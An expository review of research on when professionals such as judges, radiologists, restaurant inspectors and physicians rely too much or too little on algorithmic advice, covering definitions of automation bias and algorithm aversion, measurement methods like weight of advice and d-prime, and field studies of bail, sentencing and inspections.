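# When experienced professionals rely too much or too little on algorithmic advice

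## What counts as relying too much or too little on a tool

Radiologists, judges, auditors, inspectors and examiners assess cases for a living and are accountable for their decisions. Many of these professional reviewers now see an algorithm's advice before they decide. The algorithm, or tool, may be a statistical formula that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, an image classifier that marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, or a language model that summarises a file. Since the 1950s, psychologists have argued about how people treat such advice, and their findings conflict.

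Some studies find that people ignore good advice. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reprinted the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, a study that gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to resist the system, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Other studies find that people follow bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, described the same conflict between research that finds people overconfident in AI and research that finds they grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise.

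Both findings can be true, of different people or of the same person on different tasks. But some of the conflict arises because researchers use the same few terms for different measures, so a reviewer can look careful on one measure and stubborn on another.

### The four outcomes

When a case has a yes-or-no answer, the tool's advice is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

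| | Reviewer accepts the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance and under-reliance in this way. When the task is to estimate a number, a reviewer can move part of the way towards the advice, so under-reliance also includes giving good advice too little weight.

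The table leaves out what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice. Suppose an auditor judges a set of accounts to be clean, the tool wrongly agrees, and she signs them off. She has accepted wrong advice, but the tool did not change her judgment. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. The auditor's case counts as over-reliance under the simple definition but has no label under a narrower scheme that looks at changes of mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the narrower scheme, in which over-reliance happens only when someone starts with the right answer and changes it after seeing wrong advice. Researchers who use the simple definition will therefore count as over-reliance some errors that the reviewer would have made without the tool.

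When a tool gives a warning only if it detects something, the absence of a warning also works as advice. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as recalling a healthy patient because the tool marked a harmless shadow. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that counted the two errors separately. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, and half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid could err and that their gauges could not.

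The students in this experiment thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, yet they still relied on it too much. They also did better overall than the students without it, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so a tool can improve overall performance even when it causes new errors.

Omission errors also occur outside the cockpit. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software.

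### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition from Mosier's group, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In this strict sense, automation bias is a process in which reviewers rely on the tool's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. In the loose sense, it is any acceptance of wrong advice, whatever the reason.

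Two radiologists can accept the same wrong suggestion for different reasons. One may never have looked closely at the image, while the other studied it, found it hard to read and deferred to the tool. Only the first shows automation bias in the strict sense, but both are counted in the same cell of the table. Alberdi et al. (2009) objected even to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause that nobody has established. They pointed out that managers tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

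Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the newer term "algorithm aversion" in *Algorithm Aversion* for forecasters who choose a human over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, collected two dozen definitions from the 2015 paper and other work published up to 2020, and found that they differ a good deal. Some researchers use the term for discounting advice from a computer more heavily than identical advice from a person, some for ignoring a tool once people know it can be wrong, and others for a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore, whose definition is in the collection, complained that researchers cite the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it studied the effect of seeing one err. Filiz and colleagues reserve the term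 for people who know that the algorithm is better and still turn it down.

In the strict sense, algorithm aversion means using advice less because it comes from an algorithm, or dropping an algorithm after an error that one would forgive in a person. The term is also used loosely for any under-reliance on an algorithm. A judge who gives equally little weight to a risk score and a probation officer's report under-relies on the score if the score is good, perhaps because he thinks highly of his own judgement. To show aversion in the strict sense, an experimenter has to compare the tool with a human adviser who gives the same advice.

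### Measuring how far advice moves a judgement

When the judgement is a number, researchers usually measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The tool's estimate is 60%, and she revises hers to 45%. She has moved 5 of the 20 percentage points between her first estimate and the tool's, so the weight of advice is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it fully.

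*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI tool moved about 54% of the way. Neither figure shows by itself that people rely too much or too little on advice. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is about as accurate as the reviewer and makes independent errors, but the reviewer should move further if the tool is much more accurate and less far if it is much less accurate.

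The measure also has practical defects. If the pathologist's first estimate equals the tool's, the formula divides by zero. If the two differ by only 2 points, a one-point change toward the tool's estimate produces a weight of 0.5. Values fall below 0 when people move away from the advice and rise above 1 when they overshoot it. Many researchers clip these values to between 0 and 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect.

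The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was right. To account for this, medical researchers count negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturns a reviewer's correct first judgement. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate tumour cell percentages on 20 images, and then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI tool's predictions. They found a negative consultation rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review had found across medical specialties.

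A negative consultation is stronger evidence of harm than a count of accepted errors, because it shows that the reviewer could do better alone. But people who read the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes reach different conclusions, so some of the changes attributed to the tool may have happened without it. The measure also requires a record of the first judgement, which doesn't exist where reviewers see the case and the advice together.

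### Telling right advice from wrong advice

Low over-reliance may not be a sign of good judgement. In an invented example, a tool gives the right answer on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two reviewers work through all of them with its advice.

| | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Final answers correct (of 100) | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A** | 85 | 8 | 87 | 0.75 |
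| **Reviewer B** | 60 | 3 | 67 | 0.95 |

A gets 87 answers right, 85 by accepting right advice and 2 by rejecting wrong advice. B gets 67 right, 60 by accepting right advice and 7 by rejecting wrong advice. A manager who looked only at over-reliance would prefer B, who accepted wrong advice 3 times compared with A's 8, even though B also rejected right advice 30 times.

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates a reviewer's discrimination from their readiness to accept advice, which these totals mix together. In this model, each piece of advice leaves the reviewer with an impression of how sound it is, and the reviewer accepts whatever passes some threshold. Right advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice. Discrimination is the difference between how sound right and wrong advice seem on average.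 Readiness to accept depends on where the reviewer sets the threshold.

The usual measure of discrimination is d-prime. To compute it, take the share of right advice that the reviewer accepts and the share of wrong advice, convert each into a position on the normal curve, and subtract. A accepts 94.4% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong. These correspond to 1.59 and 0.84 standard deviations above the middle of the curve, so d-prime is about 0.75. B accepts 66.7% and 30%, which correspond to 0.43 and −0.52, so d-prime is about 0.95. (The calculation assumes that both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread.)

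B is slightly better than A at telling right advice from wrong, but much less willing to accept either. B loses far more correct answers through this reluctance than B gains from better discrimination. If B kept the same discrimination but accepted advice as readily as A does, B would end with about 88 correct answers, 21 more than B's actual total and only one more than A's. B could hardly beat the tool alone, because with a d-prime of 0.95 and a tool that is right nine times in ten, the best policy is to accept almost everything, which yields about 90 correct answers.

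The comparison includes only ten wrong answers. If A had accepted 7 of them instead of 8, A's d-prime would have been about 1.07 and the ranking would have flipped. Comparing total errors also assumes that all errors are equally bad. B makes 5 fewer errors of over-reliance than A and 25 more of under-reliance, so B is the better reviewer if accepting wrong advice is more than five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, which could well be true in some kinds of work.

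In the example, we cannot infer good judgement from the over-reliance rate alone, because a reviewer who rejected 70% of all advice at random would also accept about 3 of the 10 wrong answers.

A similar pattern appears in the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right on 75% of trials. People accepted 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice with one version of the interface, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another. By the same arithmetic as above, d-prime was about 0.31 and 0.38, so changing the interface did little to help people tell right advice from wrong. Final accuracy still rose from about 62% to 67%, because people accepted more advice and most of it was right. Both groups would have been more accurate, at 75%, if they had accepted all of it.

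*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction formally. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the tool's recommendation, and it separates the losses from following the tool too often or too rarely from the losses that arise when a person cannot tell which recommendations to follow. The two kinds of loss call for different remedies. Urging B to trust the tool more would help a lot, while teaching B to spot errors better would hardly help unless B also accepted more recommendations.

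### A study that counts both errors

Most experiments test for either over-reliance or under-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted both errors in the same people. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey and included only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

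Participants had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They counted errors only when the advice came from an AI and only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves.

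Kahn and colleagues reported that the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The two groups rejected right advice at almost the same rate, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. The researchers concluded that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public, that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms, and that aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups.

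The reported rates of automation bias are about half what they should be, because they include trials where the AI's advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The percentages are based on 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets. Each participant had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so one would expect about 1,560 and 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The published figures are so close to these that they must include both right and wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. It gives rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These are the better figures to use, and they still show less automation bias among the cadets.

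The rates for rejecting right advice have a worse problem. If the advice was right in about half of the trials, both groups "rejected" right advice around 90% of the time, probably because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

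The two error rates cannot be compared directly, because a person in this study has to change an answer to show automation bias but only has to keep it to show aversion. Someone who never read the recommendations would show no automation bias, but would show aversion on 100% of right-advice trials, even with no opinion of algorithms. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A fairer comparison would divide the number of errors of each kind by the number of chances to make them, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) sets out to do for teams answering quiz questions. Over-reliance would be the share of right first answers that people abandon for wrong advice, and under-reliance would be the share of wrong first answers that they keep despite right advice.

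The experiment can test for algorithm aversion in the strict sense because some of the advice came from a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases after advice from the AI and in 6.1% after advice from the analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both slightly favoured the AI, so there is no evidence that either group discounted advice because it came from a machine.

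It is unclear whether the cadets are better at distinguishing right advice from wrong or merely slower to accept advice, as Reviewer B is. Overall, they changed their answers only about half as often as the public did, which would lower their rate of over-reliance even if they could not spot any errors. But they were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing. The cadets therefore probably had fewer wrong first answers for right advice to correct, yet they switched after right advice about as often as the public did. They also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source as thoroughly tested, while the public barely responded to the description. Both results suggest that the cadets are better at telling right advice from wrong, though a breakdown by first answer would be stronger evidence.

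The study provides less evidence about experienced professionals. The cadets were students with an average age under 23, recruited from an introductory course in international relations for a small amount of course credit. They differed from the public sample in military training and knowledge of AI, but the two groups also mostly differed in nationality, and the public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Nobody in either group identified aircraft for a living or was accountable for mistakes. The experiment also could not record omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after a recommendation had appeared.

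## The case that experts discount tools that outperform them

Professionals often reject advice that is better than their own judgement. One long-standing explanation is that they overrate that judgement. On this view, a formula that combines a few facts the same way every time will usually beat an expert who weighs many facts differently from case to case. Experts who can overrule the formula will do so too often, because almost every case has some feature that makes it look like an exception. The problem gets worse with knowledge, because people who know more about a field can find more of these features.

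### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction, a trained person studies a file, perhaps meets the patient or prisoner, and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines recorded facts, such as age, test scores and past offences, by a fixed rule. Meehl gathered about twenty studies that had used both methods to predict, for example, whether students would succeed in training or parolees would reoffend. In all but one, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) suggest in *Algorithm appreciation* that Meehl's book may contain the first scholarly reference to distrust of algorithms, because he discussed how sceptically experts received such results.

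Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. The dispute is about how often professionals have information this decisive and how often they only think they do.

When Dawes, Faust and Meehl published *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* in 1989, there were nearly 100 comparisons of the two methods. They argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula treat too many cases as exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. They also suggested that clinicians might beat the formula if they overruled it less often, but said nobody had tested this properly.

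Overruling a good formula is hard to do well. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert overrules it in 20. If the expert picks those 20 at random, about 4 of the overrides will correct an error and about 16 will create one, so the number of right answers will fall from 80 to about 68. To improve on the formula, the expert has to be right in more than half of the overrides, although the formula is wrong in only a fifth of all cases. A more accurate formula makes fewer errors, so they are harder to find.

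Dawes, Faust and Meehl described an experiment by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians used the results of intelligence tests to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A formula got 83% of new cases right. Working from the same data, inexperienced clinicians got 63% right and experienced ones 58%. When they also saw the formula's answer, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%, but both groups would have done better by copying it. The experienced clinicians gained more from the formula than the novices did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that clinicians overrule formulas too often, but not the claim that experience makes them worse.

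### Experiments on knowledge and advice

Better evidence for the second claim came from *Factors Influencing the Use of a Decision Rule in a Probabilistic Task*, by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986). In one experiment, people looked at the records of three baseball players and guessed which had won that season's award for most valuable player. They also had a simple rule, based on where each player's team had finished in the league. People who knew a great deal about baseball used the rule less than people who knew a moderate amount, got fewer answers right, and were more confident in their answers.

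In the other experiment, participants judged from a few grades whether students had graduated with honours, and they were given a rule that was right 70% of the time. Those offered a reward for performing well used the rule less and did worse, apparently because they tried to beat it. However, no one in either experiment judged cases for a living, and knowing a lot about baseball is not the same as professional training.

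Logg and colleagues tested professionals in the fourth experiment of their paper. They recruited 70 people who worked in national security, most of them employees or contractors of the United States government, and 301 members of the public from an online marketplace. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and gave the probability of three events:

- Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016.
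- A North American country, the European Union or one of its members would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016.
- The United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017.

Participants then saw advice and could revise their answers. The advice was the same number for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

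Members of the public gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the typical 30%. Averaged over both labels, the professionals gave the advice about 0.6 of a standard deviation less weight than the public did. The two groups were about equally accurate on the three forecasts when the advice was labelled as human, but the public were more accurate when it was labelled as algorithmic. Logg and colleagues concluded that ignoring the algorithm's advice had made the professionals less accurate.

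It is less certain that the experts lost accuracy than that they gave the advice little weight. Logg and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The advice gave the Tesla event a 20% chance, the sanctions 12% and the British departure 54%. The Tesla event didn't happen, because the company fell 3,770 cars short of the threshold. The other two did, with sanctions imposed on 29 December 2016 and Britain giving notice in March 2017. The advice therefore scored 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42, an average of 0.68, while someone who answered 50% to all three questions would have scored 0.5. The advice may still have helped people whose own first forecasts were worse. But two of the three events nearly went the other way, and different outcomes could have changed which group looked more accurate.

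The two groups differed in sex and age as well as expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, and they were seven years older on average than the public. Not all of the professionals were habitual forecasters, since they rated how often they made forecasts at work at 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.3 for the public.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Experimenters can tell whether rejecting advice was a mistake because they know the right answer. In real work, the decision often determines whether anyone learns the answer. When a judge jails a defendant whom a tool would have released, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have committed a crime. When an inspector skips a restaurant, nobody finds out how dirty its kitchen was. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Looking only at cases with known outcomes doesn't solve it, because the professional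 chose those cases. A judge releases the defendants who seem safe, and they may behave better than the jailed defendants with the same risk scores would have.

Even when every outcome is known, a professional may have a different goal from the one the tool was designed to meet. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) treat preferring a human to an algorithm as an apparent mistake only when the algorithm is better at forecasting or at reaching an identified goal. When nobody knows which is better, the preference may or may not be a mistake.

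In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies on their risk of reoffending, and to recommend that those with low scores avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of the people with the recommendation avoided incarceration, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

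Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the whole policy, without trying to decide which overrides were mistakes. They compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the reform. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Since judges had shifted punishment from low scorers to high scorers, reoffending should have fallen if the scores had helped them identify dangerous people.

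Stevenson and Doleac found that leniency toward young defendants, rather than overconfidence, explained at least part of the judges' departures from the tool's advice. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants got high risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed the tool fully, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points. In the journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. A judge who objected to those longer sentences could have assessed a defendant's risk correctly and still overruled the score.

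In other studies, judges discounted the advice of such tools but still responded to it. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions found that the recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

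Bail is a fairer test of judges' predictions than sentencing, because the law gives judges a narrower goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they often overruled the recommendation for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

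Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants. At the same rate, the algorithm would release the 70 with the lowest scores. If the judge follows the scores but is stricter or more lenient than the official cutoff, the two groups of 70 will be the same people. If the judge instead jails 15 of the algorithm's 70 and releases 15 defendants with higher scores, the judge is treating the scores as wrong about those 30 people. The judge's choices are better than the algorithm's if the judge's 70 commit less misconduct than the algorithm's 70 would have.

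The selective-labels problem concerns the 15 defendants the judge jailed. To estimate how they would have behaved if released, Angelova and colleagues relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges release many and others nearly all. The researchers tracked how the misconduct rate changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extended that trend to a judge who would release everyone below the score. They repeated this at many cutoffs to cover the range of release rates.

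In one study, judges' overrides of an algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information that it lacked. These judges had about as many years of experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

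The weaker judges made the kind of errors that Dawes, Faust and Meehl had described. They gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an address in another state. They also overreacted to striking events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable drop in misconduct.

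The finding by Angelova and colleagues is the strongest real-world evidence that professionals mistakenly overrule good tools, although it depends on an estimate of how defendants would have behaved if released. The results were similar when they extended the trend in different ways, calculated bounds instead, or counted only some kinds of misconduct. The finding also concerns each judge's overrides taken together, so a judge who does worse than the algorithm overall may still have been right to overrule it in many individual cases.

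Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overruled a job test made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that many doctors who departed from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, chose no better than at random.

### Restaurant inspectors in Boston

Boston's restaurant inspectors don't have time to visit every restaurant as often as they should, so they have to choose which ones to visit. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial the researchers ran with the city in February and March 2016. For each two-week period, inspectors listed restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. The city then combined the top restaurants on that list with the restaurants ranked highest by two algorithms, shuffled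 them, and asked inspectors to work down the new list. The simpler algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other was a machine-learning model that also used data from Yelp, the customer-review website.

In a later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) compared the restaurants that only one of the three methods had ranked in its top 20. Each violation earned 1 to 5 points, depending on how serious it was.

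| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors only** | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| **Simple algorithm only** | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| **Machine-learning model only** | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

*The algorithms' points add the estimated differences to the inspectors' average.*

Inspectors were half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own, and nearly all of them favoured their own choices. Yet when they did visit the algorithms' choices, they found violations worth about five more points than at their own, the equivalent of one extra violation of the most serious kind.

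Glaeser and colleagues examined whether the inspectors had good reasons for this by looking at other things the department cared about. Inspectors said they skipped restaurants mainly to save travel, but an unvisited restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one they went to next. The restaurants they chose had gone slightly longer since their last inspection, at 181 days compared with 165 and 153 for the two algorithms' choices, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Inspectors also did not target more serious violations or more popular restaurants.

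The selective-labels problem is harder to rule out here than in the bail study. Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists. If they skipped the algorithms' choices that they didn't suspect were dirty, the algorithms would look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found that the visited restaurants did not come from higher up the algorithms' rankings than the inspectors'. But rank doesn't reflect what an inspector knows about a particular kitchen, and the researchers acknowledged that the unvisited restaurants might have been much cleaner.

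It is also unclear what the inspectors' lists measured. The city asked for the order in which they intended to make their visits, and some may have planned around things other than likely violations. In 2019, Glaeser and colleagues warned that their results did not show that inspectors were making poor decisions. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) concluded in the published paper, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, that inspectors overruled the algorithms partly to serve the department's other aims, but without improving outcomes. This is a weaker criticism than overconfidence, but the overrides still left the city with fewer violations found.

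Glaeser and colleagues also interviewed other inspection departments. In one that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of its 36 inspectors never used them. Among those whose length of service was known, use was highest in the group with six to nine years in the department. Six of those 7 inspectors used the recommendations, compared with 4 of the 7 newest and 5 of the 10 with more than twelve years. The groups are tiny, but there is no sign in them that people simply use tools less as they gain experience.

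### Danish doctors and an AI signal

Neither the judges nor the inspectors could compare the tool with another source of equal accuracy. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, arranged such a comparison for 372 primary care physicians from 21.5% of Denmark's clinics. The physicians read descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. They judged how likely an infection was and chose a treatment, then answered again after receiving a diagnostic signal.

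For each physician, the researchers randomly labeled the signal as either an AI prediction or the result of a dipstick test, a common urine test for signs of infection. They kept the accuracy the same, so a physician who cared only about accuracy would have responded equally to both.

The physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than in response to a dipstick. About a third of them largely ignored the AI, which could account for most of the gap. If a third did not respond to the AI at all and the rest treated it like a dipstick, the average response would fall by 33%. The physicians who ignored the AI worked at clinics that used less technology, but Huang and colleagues found that they resembled the others in clinical practice and prescribing.

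This is good evidence that doctors discount a signal because it comes from AI, since no difference in accuracy justified the discount, but it is weaker evidence that the discount harms patients. The physicians who used the AI treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, though they were not. When they also saw a second signal that added nothing new, they counted the same evidence twice. As a result, the AI signal led to more antibiotic prescribing, so relying on it more would not necessarily have improved these doctors' decisions.

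The experiment used hypothetical patients and AI tools, according to its registration, *AI adoption in primary care* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2025). Doctors have used dipsticks for years, but nobody in the study had used this AI, and the physicians might have been just as wary of an unfamiliar laboratory test. The 41% figure also compares their response to AI with their response to a dipstick, not with the ideal response, and they may have relied on the dipstick too much.

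### Distrust of algorithms or confidence in oneself

Professionals can under-rely on a tool without distrusting algorithms. The Boston inspectors are the clearest example, because the city did not tell them that an algorithm had chosen the extra restaurants. They knew only that the city's data team had used data to find restaurants likely to have violations, and they reportedly liked the idea. The bail and sentencing studies cannot test for algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because they do not compare the risk score with advice from a human.

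Where researchers have compared advice from algorithms with advice from people, experts have discounted both. The national security professionals in the experiment by Logg and colleagues gave little weight to the advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from people. Logg and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced lawyers gave less weight than law students to other people's estimates of a verdict.

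Members of the public are also attached to their own judgement, but less strongly than experts. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people whose forecast should determine their bonus. 88% chose a statistical model when the alternative was another participant, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves.

People can give an algorithm more weight than a human adviser and still underuse it more. Logg and colleagues gave 671 people advice on a visual estimate, either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully, participants gave the person's advice an average weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for one stranger's guess and close to 1 for an average of 314, so participants fell short by about 0.26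 with the person and about 0.66 with the algorithm.

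## The case that experts defer to tools that are wrong

Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and accept advice that the available evidence contradicts. The main explanation is that checking a tool seems wasteful when it is usually right, so reviewers turn their attention to other work and miss the occasional error. If this is correct, even conscientious reviewers will over-rely on a tool, and the problem may get worse as tools improve.

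### Why reviewers stop checking a good tool

Suppose a tool assesses tax returns for an inspector, who can verify any of its conclusions in ten minutes. If the tool is wrong about 20 returns in every 100, she has to check about five to find an error, which takes 50 minutes. If it is wrong about only 2 in every 100, she has to check about 50, which takes more than eight hours, and she will spend nearly all of that time confirming that the tool was right.

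A professional who reviews tax returns with the help of a tool may begin by checking every return. After weeks of agreeing with the tool, she starts to skim. Nothing seems to go wrong, because the tool is usually right and nobody discovers the errors it does make. She concludes that she can safely check less, and spends the time on other cases. When the tool next makes a mistake, she doesn't open the document in the file that would expose it.

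Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) proposed an explanation of this kind in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, which reported the simulated-cockpit experiment with 80 students. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces this view to the idea that people spend as little mental effort as they can, whatever they believe about the machine. It contrasts this with the view of Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who blamed excessive trust. In their account, people who trust a tool more than its record justifies shift their attention from the raw evidence to other tasks, and the habit grows stronger each time nothing goes wrong. The two views are compatible, since trusting a tool gives a busy person a reason to save effort.

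An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) supports the idea that attention affects whether people catch a tool's errors. Participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of them.

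Professional reviewers often have only one task, yet they still over-rely on tools. In their review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. They linked the bias to overall mental load, which may come from one difficult case as well as from several competing tasks. They warned that few studies had tested for the bias statistically against a control group.

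### Failing to look, and looking but still yielding

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which people follow a tool without looking at the evidence against it, from "strong" automation bias, in which people look at that evidence and follow the tool anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as giving the tool unwarranted authority.

When a professional follows a tool that is wrong, it is often hard to tell why. In a flight simulation that Mosier and colleagues ran in 1992, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. The cockpit instruments contradicted the automated checklist, but a pilot who shut down the wrong engine might not have read them, might have read them without taking them in, or might have trusted the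 checklist more.

Other experiments suggest that both kinds occur. In a thesis on prescribing software, Goddard summarises work by Skitka and colleagues (2000), who attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to a mixture of overlooked information and a belief that the aid had better judgement. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, this belief predicted commission errors only weakly in that research, but strongly in an earlier experiment where participants could easily see all the relevant information.

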